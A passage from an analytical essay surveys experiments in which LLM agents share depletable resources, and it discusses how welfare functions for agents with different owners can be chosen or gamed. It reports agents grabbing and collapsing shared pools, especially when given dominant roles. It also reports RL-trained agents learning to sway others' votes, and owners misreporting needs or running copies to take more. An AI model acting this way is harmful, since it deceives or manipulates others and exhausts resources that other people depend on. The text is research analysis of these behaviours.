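The most direct way to test the effect of the objective is to change only the objective. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with the small, cheap models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for either a collective strategy (described with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") or a selfish one ("opportunistic", "self-interested"). The same model then turned its strategy into a short program that could play without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 agents affordable.

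The shared-resource game has n agents and lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses to take either 1/(2n) of the stock (restraint) or 1/n (intensive use). A full stock refills completely if everyone shows restraint, but is gone after one round if everyone chooses intensive use.

A single intensive user does less harm in a larger group. In a group of four, it reduces a full stock to 84 per cent by the next round, compared with 99 per cent in a group of 64. The agent doubles its own harvest for the round in both cases.

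The instruction changed behaviour. Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective strategies achieved high totals at every size, whereas groups with a majority of their selfish strategies did worse as group size increased. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of instructions, but a group of 64 of its collective strategies reached a total only halfway between the worst and best possible. Telling every Gemini agent to put the group first was therefore not enough at that size. The experiment doesn't show why, but poor coordination is a plausible cause because the agents were anonymous and could not communicate.

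Willis and colleagues also let 512 simulated users copy one another's choice of model and instruction, favoring choices that had earned more. They repeated this for two other games. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the proceeds equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes.

| Game | Total achieved, groups of 4 | Total achieved, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
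|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

The choice of model accounts for much of the 91 per cent. In groups of four, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, and nearly half of those users had given it a selfish instruction.

In the large groups, the poor results come mostly from the objective, and Claude's and GPT's results suggest that a collective instruction would fix this if every user gave one. But each user gains by switching to a selfish instruction, so the users face the same problem that the agents had, and somebody has to get them all to adopt the collective one. The strategies were also fixed in advance, so an agent could not change its approach after seeing the stock decline.

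### A reserve that self-interest could have preserved

Self-interested agents may deplete a shared resource for reasons other than self-interest, so *Draining the Energy Commons* compares what language models did with two calculated benchmarks. Four copies of one model run households that produce electricity by day and use it at night. After using its own surplus, each household is 2.75 kWh short, so the four need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running and mentioned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask any agent to preserve the reserve. The agents could cut their demand, but could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

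The researchers changed the regrowth rate so that demand went from 80 to 120 per cent of the fastest possible regrowth. The table gives the average shortfall of the reserve below its half-full level, where 0 means no shortfall and 1 means an empty reserve throughout.

| | Demand at 80% of peak regrowth | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
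| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Benchmark: each household for itself, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Benchmark: each household for itself, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark: social planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The social planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their total service. At 120 per cent, ignoring wear on the reserve, the households could have kept it half full by giving up a combined total of about 1.8 kWh a night, less than 5 per cent of what they use. In 29 of the 30 runs, they nearly emptied it and then had to buy power from the grid. They made between 93 and 99 per cent of those purchases in the last 12 of the 24 rounds.

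At γ = 0.95, even households that care only about themselves would have kept the reserve. The researchers therefore conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion. They cannot say whether the models did not plan far enough ahead, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate.

That conclusion depends on the discount factor, which the models were not given. At γ = 0.90 and the highest demand, self-interested households run the reserve down while a planner still preserves it. The model pool has a similar range of discount factors, between 0.5 and 5/6, in which a group objective prevents depletion. If the models give later service as little weight as their behaviour suggests, telling them to maximise the group's service might have prevented depletion. The experiment included no such instruction, so the objective remains a possible cause.

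At 120 per cent, asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10, which suggests that poor planning or forecasting contributed to it. Longer reasoning did not help GPT or Grok.

False beliefs about a stock can also speed up its decline. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told competing agents that green production would regenerate a shared biosphere, although green production only slowed the damage. Agents that could see the biosphere's current level depleted it less. A fairer objective would not have given them this information.

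### One agent with the right to take the rest

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested separately whether models understand the stock they are depleting. The set-up follows a 2011 laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars, which doubles after each of up to 12 rounds and collapses if it falls below 12 dollars. Ordinary agents can take at most 30 dollars a round. In three variants, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the first, this agent is a "boss" with the same 30-dollar limit. In the second, it is a "king" that may take everything left. In the third, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

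An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves. If the other three agents take 15 each from a full pool, a king that takes the remaining 75 earns 25 once. If it takes only 15 instead, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 and the pool refills, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds. Even a completely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round.

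Few of them did. The table shows the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average fall from equal agents, eleven models | | 34.5% | 72.7% | 87.3% |

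The good results among equal agents come partly from the payoff rule, which rewards agents directly for leaving stock in the pool, whereas GovSim has no such reward.

Borah then gave six of the models separate questions about the game. All of them calculated the next round's stock almost perfectly, and they chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab at least 92 per cent of the time. Poor arithmetic therefore does not explain the collapses. Lack of coordination is not a convincing explanation either, because the king can see the others' harvests before choosing its own.

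The remaining explanation is the agents' objective, but ordinary self-interest does not fit the results. Groups of four equal GPT-4o-mini agents earned 1,032 in total, or about 258 each. With a king, the pool collapsed in the first round and all four agents together earned 42, so the king earned far less than it would have as an equal. The role seems to have changed the model's objective. Human readers of a sample of the agents' reasoning generally judged the dominant agents more individualistic than their subordinates. An instruction to maximise the group's total might correct this, and so might a reminder to maximise one's own payoff over the whole game. Neither remedy was tested, because the prompts were neutral between cooperation and greed. The smaller fall under a boss suggests that capping the dominant agent's harvest is a surer protection.

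### Better coordination with the same goal

A group can also improve greatly without any change in its stated goal. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could not communicate. They kept the task and the model the same and changed only the reasoning steps each agent followed before harvesting. They averaged the results over 50 games in each of GovSim's three scenarios.

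| How each agent reasons | Rounds survived, out of 12 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the situation, then act | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predict the others' actions, then respond | 3.9 | 207 |
| Work out how the work or resource should be divided, then take one's own part | 10.2 | 400 |

Predicting the others helped little because an agent that expects them to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest before they do, which is the fear motive again. Under the third method, every agent reads the same description of the situation and decides whether the group needs to divide the resource. If so, it uses its label, from A0 to A4, to identify its own part. Since all five agents reason alike, they tend to choose the same division without talking.

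But agreeing on a division was not enough. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents judge whether their shares overlap, the pool lasted only about 7 rounds. They say the agents then divided the pool's full capacity instead of the harvest it could sustain. In the model pool, each agent would take 20 units instead of 10, which would empty it.

These results are the best evidence that coordination by itself can be the problem. They are not quite a clean test, because asking an agent to work out a division for the whole team may also encourage it to think as a team member. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that such hints matter. They added a description of the agents' relations to GovSim prompts and left the task unchanged. In groups of three, friendly relations produced clearly better results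 than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Whether friendly relations also produced better results than no description depended on the model. Describing the agents' relations can therefore change how a group harvests without any change to the welfare function.

### Laws that agents write and vote on

So far the agents have had to follow the designer's rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, but the elected leader could only guide the discussion. Rehm let agents make binding laws. After each harvest, they could propose laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, fined agents, moved fish between accounts or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal and showed voters a preview of its effects, and the proposal took effect if a majority voted for it.

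Rehm ran eight models five times each under three levels of scarcity. The main measure, intact survival, requires the game to last 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expulsion does not count as starvation, so a community that has expelled members can still count as intact.

| Harvest the lake can sustain (the five agents need 35) | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
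| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, law-making raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). At the intermediate level, the surplus from the early rounds exactly covers the later shortage, but only if the agents save it.

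A harvest of 28 units feeds four agents and leaves nothing for the fifth. Sharing it equally gives each agent 5.6 units, which is too little for anyone, as in the survival dilemma for maximin. The agents recognised that expelling one agent would leave enough for the rest, and they often proposed expulsion. But across all three levels of scarcity, only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named the agents to be expelled passed. At the harshest level, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents at once, although the lake could still have fed four.

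Three changes to the harshest setting show what was missing:

- Extended reasoning raised intact survival to 27.5 per cent. The agents proposed more expulsions and passed more of them, and every intact community had expelled someone.
- A treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5 per cent, mostly with all five agents still present. Once the lake has fully declined, it falls 7 units short each round. The gap over 12 rounds is therefore at most 84 units, and the treasury could cover it if the agents passed a law to distribute it.
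- Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised it only to 15 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since expulsions then passed automatically, the vote cannot have been the only obstacle.

Rehm tested what influenced the agents' votes by showing them the same expulsion law many times with different short notes beside it. Explaining the lake's shortfall made little difference, so the agents probably did not reject such laws mainly because they were unaware of the state of the stock. Notes about what to value had much larger effects. Under fatal scarcity, 34 per cent of agents accepted their own expulsion without a note, 91 per cent after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after a sentence about self-interest.

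This suggests that the agents' objective was an important cause, and that words can change that objective. But the note about duty affected single ballots, and it is unclear whether it would save a community over a whole game. The designer would also have to say what the duty requires, because in the earlier example maximising the number of survivors favours expelling one agent, while maximin applied to survival is indifferent.

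Another experiment casts doubt on whether the voters were following any impartial welfare function. Rehm took an expulsion law from one of the games and delayed its effect until a later crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. The delayed law passed 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it. When the ballot for the delayed law included a truthful line naming the future victim, approval fell to 32.6 per cent, mainly because agents turned against laws that would expel them. A symmetric welfare function gives the same result whichever of several identical agents loses, so the name alone should not change anyone's vote.

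### Rules evolved against a welfare score

A designer can also write the welfare function down as a score and search for instructions that raise it. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with six agents running GPT-OSS-120B. Two teams of three gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid for 40 turns and deposit them in building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least. A "constitution" is a ranked list of rules in plain language, and its score is

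0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. A language model proposed changes to the rules over 30 iterations, and the search kept those that scored well.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survivors | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written once by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
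| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution begins with a rule to deposit needed resources immediately and has agents broadcast only when they find a cluster of resources. Agents spent 0.9 per cent of their actions on communication and other social acts under the evolved rules, compared with 62 per cent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

Poor coordination explains most of the difference. The first constitution already required agents to help their team and harm nobody, but it didn't specify what to do next, so they kept sending messages when they could have been working. More specific rules fixed this without giving the agents a more generous aim.

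The score is also limited as a welfare function. Kumar and colleagues include survival to protect the worst-off, but the simulation always eliminates four of the six agents, so no constitution can raise survival above a third. Among peaceful constitutions, the search could improve only productivity. The comparison with Claude's rules is also uneven, because the search received feedback on the score throughout, while the prompt printed in the paper explains the game without mentioning the score. The paper nevertheless describes Claude as knowing the objective.

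The resources in this game reappear at random, regardless of how much the agents leave, so the evolved rules offer little guidance on conserving a stock. An instruction to deposit as fast as possible could be disastrous in a fishery. Kumar and colleagues leave to future research whether evolved constitutions work in other environments.

### Training language models on rewards

Developers can also train language models inside a game, as with the grid agents, and the same problems arise. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models start out fairly cooperative, but standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas makes them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. This method raised the joint payoff in three two-player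 games, and the trained agents held up against greedy partners. This is some evidence that the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for a larger group or a resource that regrows.

Models seem to learn closely what the reward counts. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents trained on games such as Avalon, in which players have to work out who is secretly working against them, learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly counted that effect. A designer who wants to improve the group's welfare therefore has a reason to include it directly in the reward. A shared reward has its own difficulties, though, as shown by the language-model pairs that became lazy on mathematics problems.

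No published experiment seems to have trained language models on a group total, Nash welfare or the return of the worst-off agent in one renewable commons and then tested them in a different commons. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained to share a fishery fairly would also share a computing budget or a water supply fairly.

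## Choosing a welfare function for AI systems with different owners

In most of the experiments described so far, one team of researchers set every agent's reward. In practice, agents that share a data centre, network or power supply may work for different companies and people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect companies to deploy agents that use or manage common resources such as communication networks, web services and roads. They doubt that changing the agents' objectives will help much if self-interested developers build the agents independently. But whoever controls access to the resource could still apply a welfare function, as the planners did in an earlier section, or the owners could agree on one.

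### Whose return it is

Hammond and colleagues use "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for. An agent's return may be a poor measure of what its principal wants. For example, a customer using a customer-service agent wants a correct answer, the company wants short, cheap conversations, and the developer may have trained the agent on ratings from another model. If such agents share a cluster and its operator maximises the sum of these ratings, computing time goes to the agents whose ratings rise most easily, even if no one is better served.

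People who have no agent at all are missing from the calculation. Households on the same grid as a data centre, for example, have no return that a welfare function could count. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start instead from everyone whom an AI system will affect. They suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for those who are hard to ask, such as small children and animals. (Whether AI systems have interests of their own is a separate question, which nothing in this section depends on.)

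### Doubling one agent's rewards

Suppose the five agents in the model pool have five different owners, and one owner doubles all of its agent's rewards, from 1 per unit to 2. The agent behaves as before, because the same plan still has the highest return. Its behaviour would also stay the same if the owner added 10 to its reward every round, whatever happens. But either change can affect how a welfare function divides the 50 units each round.

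| Welfare function | Original rewards | First agent's rewards doubled | 10 a round added to first agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Any division | All 50 to the first agent | Any division |
| Maximin | 10 each | 5.6 to the first agent, 11.1 to each other | 2 to the first agent, 12 to each other |
| Nash welfare | 10 each | 10 each | 2 to the first agent, 12 to each other |

Doubling the first agent's reward makes each of its units count twice in the sum, but doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the divisions. Adding 10 to the agent's reward raises the sum by 10 under every division, so the sum's ranking stays the same, but Nash welfare is then calculated as if the agent already had 10 units. Maximin is sensitive to both changes.

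This matters because utilities often have no natural scale. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, a person's choices between gambles determine their utilities only up to changes of this kind. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) apply this to the price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst stable outcome. In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the stable outcome unchanged, but the price of anarchy rises from 1.5 to 1.625 when welfare is the sum of payoffs and stays at 2.25 when it is Nash welfare. A designer who sets road tolls to minimise the price of anarchy for the sum may therefore get different tolls just by changing one player's units.

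To remove the effect of added constants, Shilov and colleagues measure each agent's gain over a baseline, what the agent would have without any of the resource. In the pool, this subtracts the added 10, and Nash welfare again gives each agent 10 units. For road traffic, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) instead uses the highest cost each road user would accept as the baseline.

Whether to subtract the 10 depends on what it represents. If it comes only from how the owner keeps score, it should not affect the division. But if the first owner has a private supply of 10 units a round, subtracting it ignores that this owner needs the pool less than the others do. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the designer has to know where the 10 comes from.

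Owners could easily disagree about this. Suppose the first agent takes the 10 units it would get if its private supply were ignored, while the other four each take the 12 they would get if that supply counted. Together they take 58 units a round. The stock falls from 100 to 84 and then to 52, and the third harvest empties it, even though every owner followed a defensible idea of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) compares the welfare functions that two agents might use when they bargain over which policies to deploy. Unlike the sum and maximin, Nash welfare and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are unaffected by both kinds of rescaling. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises each agent's gain as a share of its largest possible gain.

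### What the comparability theorems allow

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets four conditions. The method must work for any set of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, rank two options only by how people rank those two, and not make anyone a dictator. Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 to include utilities, and asked which comparisons between people are meaningful. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, summarises what Sen and others found:

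| What we can compare between agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even if we can measure each agent's own gains | No acceptable rule |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | The sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Maximin |

The last two rows also assume that the rule treats all agents alike. Maximin further requires that worse-off agents count at least as much as better-off ones.

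Sen's result in the first row doesn't rule out Nash welfare, even though Nash welfare doesn't require comparable returns. The result applies to rules that rank two outcomes only by the returns in those two, and Nash welfare also uses a third outcome, the baseline. Shilov and colleagues allow one such reference point, and under their conditions the only rules left are versions of Nash welfare that may give some agents more weight than others.

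Some rules are unavailable even when both levels and gains are comparable. Roberts shows that if (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14), it must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because multiplying all the differences by the same factor changes nothing meaningful. A rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows. Nash welfare does, since it ranks (10, 10) level with (8, 12.5) but above (6, 15), so it needs a meaningful zero.

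An earlier section treated the choice between welfare functions as a choice of how much output to give up for equality. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) objects to describing Nash welfare this way, because a trade-off between fairness and efficiency assumes that rewards are comparable across agents. The objection is strong when the agents' rewards measure different things. But if all the rewards are in the same unit, such as apples or kilowatt-hours, it is reasonable to ask how many units would be lost by dividing them more equally.

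The owners could also try to agree on an exchange rate between their returns. According to *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996), any rule for combining different people's comparisons must be dictatorial if the comparisons cover only levels and differences. If ratios are meaningful too, the owners can take a weighted geometric mean of their proposed rates. For instance, if one owner says a unit for A is worth four units for B and another says it is worth one, equal weights give a rate of two. Money would provide a common unit, but then an owner's wealth would influence how much its gains count.

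### False reports

A resource manager usually has to ask owners what they need, and an owner can gain by misreporting. If the manager maximizes the sum of rewards, an owner that doubles its reported rewards gets all 50 units. Under maximin, an owner that reports half its true reward seems worse off than it is and gets 16.7 units, while the others get 8.3 each.

Exaggerating the scale of a report doesn't change the allocation under Nash welfare, but it can benefit the agent if the allocation method uses the raw size of the reports. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) gives a two-agent example and divides each report by its length as a vector, so that only the proportions between its entries matter.

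Owners can still manipulate the proportions they report. Suppose owners A and B share a data centre. A values all the computing time as much as all the bandwidth, while B values only computing time. If both report truthfully, maximising Nash welfare gives A all the bandwidth and B all the computing time. If A instead understates its interest in bandwidth by claiming to value computing time nine times as much, it gets 44 per cent of the computing time and still keeps all the bandwidth, because B has no use for it.

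An owner can also gain by lying about its baseline, the amount it would receive outside the pool. If it falsely claims that it gave up a supply of 10 units a round to join, maximising the product of everyone's gains gives it 18 units and the others 8 each.

Some false reports are unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that always pick one winner, can pick any of at least three options, and accept all possible rankings. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, somebody will sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

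The median is an exception when people choose a point on a line and each prefers options closer to their own ideal. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a chatbot's answer, with true ratings of 3, 6 and 6. If the first reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wanted, but the median stays at 6. Owners could choose a floor for the stock in the same way. If their ideal floors are 10, 40, 50, 50 and 60 units, the median is 50, and the owner who wants 10 cannot lower it by asking for 0. But the median only protects against false votes, so if most owners are impatient enough to want the pool emptied, they will honestly vote for that. The median also doesn't help divide the harvest, since each owner wants more for itself.

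### Selfish newcomers

Agents that care about the group can be easy to exploit even when everyone reports truthfully. Suppose four agents in the pool maximise the group's total at γ = 0.8, and a selfish newcomer commits to taking 30 units every round. The four do best by cutting their harvests to 5 units each. This preserves the stock and gives the group a discounted total of 250, compared with 100 if they take everything at once. The newcomer gets 60 per cent of the harvest.

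Maximin does not prevent this. If the four agents give way, each has a return of 25, while if they grab the remaining 70 units, each has only 17.5. Selfish agents would be harder to exploit, because any one of them could gain 55 units by raiding the pool instead of accepting 25, but then the pool would collapse. (Agents averse to being ahead of others were exploitable too, as an earlier section described.)

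The newcomer's plan works only if the others believe it won't back down. Hammond and colleagues point out that the ability to make credible commitments could favour more capable agents. They also note that cooperation often depends on agents being willing to punish defectors, although vengefulness is a crude way to make them willing. In the pool, an enforced quota would protect the four agents without requiring them to threaten anyone.

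Over time, selfish agents may also replace cooperative ones. In the previous section's experiments, selfish instructions spread as simulated users copied whoever had earned more. Hammond and colleagues report a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models inherited successful strategies from earlier generations. Populations of Claude maintained cooperation rates of roughly 80 to 90 per cent, while GPT-4 started near 70 per cent and declined. The models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that selection need not favour selfishness.

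### More copies

An owner can also get more of the resource by running more agents, because software is easy to copy. If the pool's manager divides a harvest of 50 units equally among all agents, and four other owners run one agent each, an owner with k copies gets 50k/(k + 4) units. One copy gets 10 units, two get 16.7 and six get 30.

The other owners have the same incentive. Suppose each owner spends one unit a round to run each agent. With one agent each, every owner gets 10 units and keeps 9. But each owner gains by adding agents until they all run eight. Each owner then still gets 10 units but keeps only 2.

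Copies can also endanger the stock. When one owner runs six agents and takes 30 units, each of the other owners gets only 5 a round. At γ = 0.8, restraint is then worth 25 to each of them and a raid 55, compared with 50 and 60 when everyone had one agent. The minimum γ at which restraint is worth as much to them as a raid rises from 5/6 to 10/11. But the owner with six copies no longer wants to raid if its copies act together, since restraint is worth 150 to it and a raid only 80.

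If group welfare is the sum of the agents' rewards, adding copies of an agent need not change it, because the pool yields 50 units whether five agents or fifty harvest it, and every division gives the same total. But if six copies serve one customer and each receives that customer's satisfaction as its reward, the sum counts the customer six times, and maximizing it gives them the whole harvest.

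The sum also becomes sensitive to added constants once the number of agents can change. If each agent gets 1 a round just for running, every new copy raises the total even if it harvests nothing. Maximising the average instead favours fewer agents in the pool, because dividing 50 units among fewer agents always gives a higher average. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) treats populations of variable size as a separate extension of utilitarian principles.

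If Nash welfare treats each copy of an agent as a separate agent, it gives every copy an equal share, so owners can gain by making copies. Counting owners instead of agents removes this incentive, provided the manager can tell who owns which agents. Conitzer and colleagues call attention to false-name-proofness, the property that nobody gains by taking part under several accounts. This property matters much more online than at a meeting where people vote by raising their hands. Identifiers for AI agents, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as a way to improve monitoring and trust, might help the manager identify owners, but an owner could still register several companies. An equal share per owner would also give a hobbyist as much as a hospital.

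Even if welfare is counted fairly, some owners will have stronger agents. Hammond and colleagues worry about "agentic inequality", in which owners with more or better agents out-negotiate or exploit others. They expect this inequality to worsen if an agent's performance depends more directly on how much its owner pays per use, and they mention subsidised access as one response.

### Who chooses the function

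The designers of an experiment usually choose the welfare function. Kumar and colleagues, for example, set the weights on productivity, survival and conflict, and deliberately gave productivity the most. Conitzer and colleagues want a more explicit process for training AI systems, based on social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions from conflicting preferences.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a language model's answers and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. When people disagree, the reward model merges their views in a way nobody chose. In one proposed alternative, several people rank the same answers and an explicit rule combines their rankings before training. In another, a model learns to predict how different people would rate each answer. The developer uses it to predict the ratings of a representative sample of the people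 affected, then combines those ratings using a chosen welfare function. A resource manager could use either method to compare plans for sharing a commons.

The rule for combining votes would still matter a lot. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

Votes also leave out how much people gain or lose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that comparisons between two options generally cannot identify the one with the higher total welfare, because very different populations can produce the same votes. The pool provides a simple example, if each owner votes for the plan that gives it more:

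| Vote | Result | Sum | Maximin and Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) against (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) | 4 to 1 for equal shares | Tie | Equal shares |
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) against (0, 12, 12, 12, 12) | 4 to 1 against equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares |

In the second vote, the majority takes everything from one owner and wastes two units, although all three welfare functions favour equal shares.

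Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then optimise any welfare function. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. But these results apply to people who answer according to their preferences, and owners competing for a resource have reasons to mislead.

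Duplicate options can skew the result, as duplicate voters can. Standard training on human feedback ranks answers much like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Adding near-duplicates of one option can change the scores of the rest, so an owner might influence the result by proposing many versions of one plan. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives, but someone has to decide which plans count as similar.

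Hammond and colleagues cite a more fundamental criticism from Zhi-Xuan and others, who argue that combining preferences is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to respect people with different values. Alternatives include contractualist approaches, which look for terms that people could accept. This criticism seems strongest where the preferences are the problem, as when most of the owners want to empty the pool. It is less helpful for deciding who gets the next hour of computing time, because the manager still has to weigh competing claims.

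Conitzer and colleagues also suggest avoiding multiple AI systems with competing goals where possible, or at least designing them to make conflict less likely. Hammond and colleagues consider using a single agent to represent several principals, which replaces the problem of cooperation with the problem of respecting everyone's preferences. For a shared resource, this agent would be a planner and would need information and enforcement, like the planners in the earlier section.

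Hammond and colleagues add that the best-known work on social choice and fair division assumes a central decision-maker who wants to combine everyone's preferences. The operator of a data centre or power grid might fill this role, but where nobody controls access, the owners have to bargain. In the pool at γ = 0.8, each owner gets 20 units if they all grab and 50 if they all hold back, so even selfish owners have reason to sign an agreement. But each would gain 10 units by breaking it while the others complied, so they would also need someone to enforce it.
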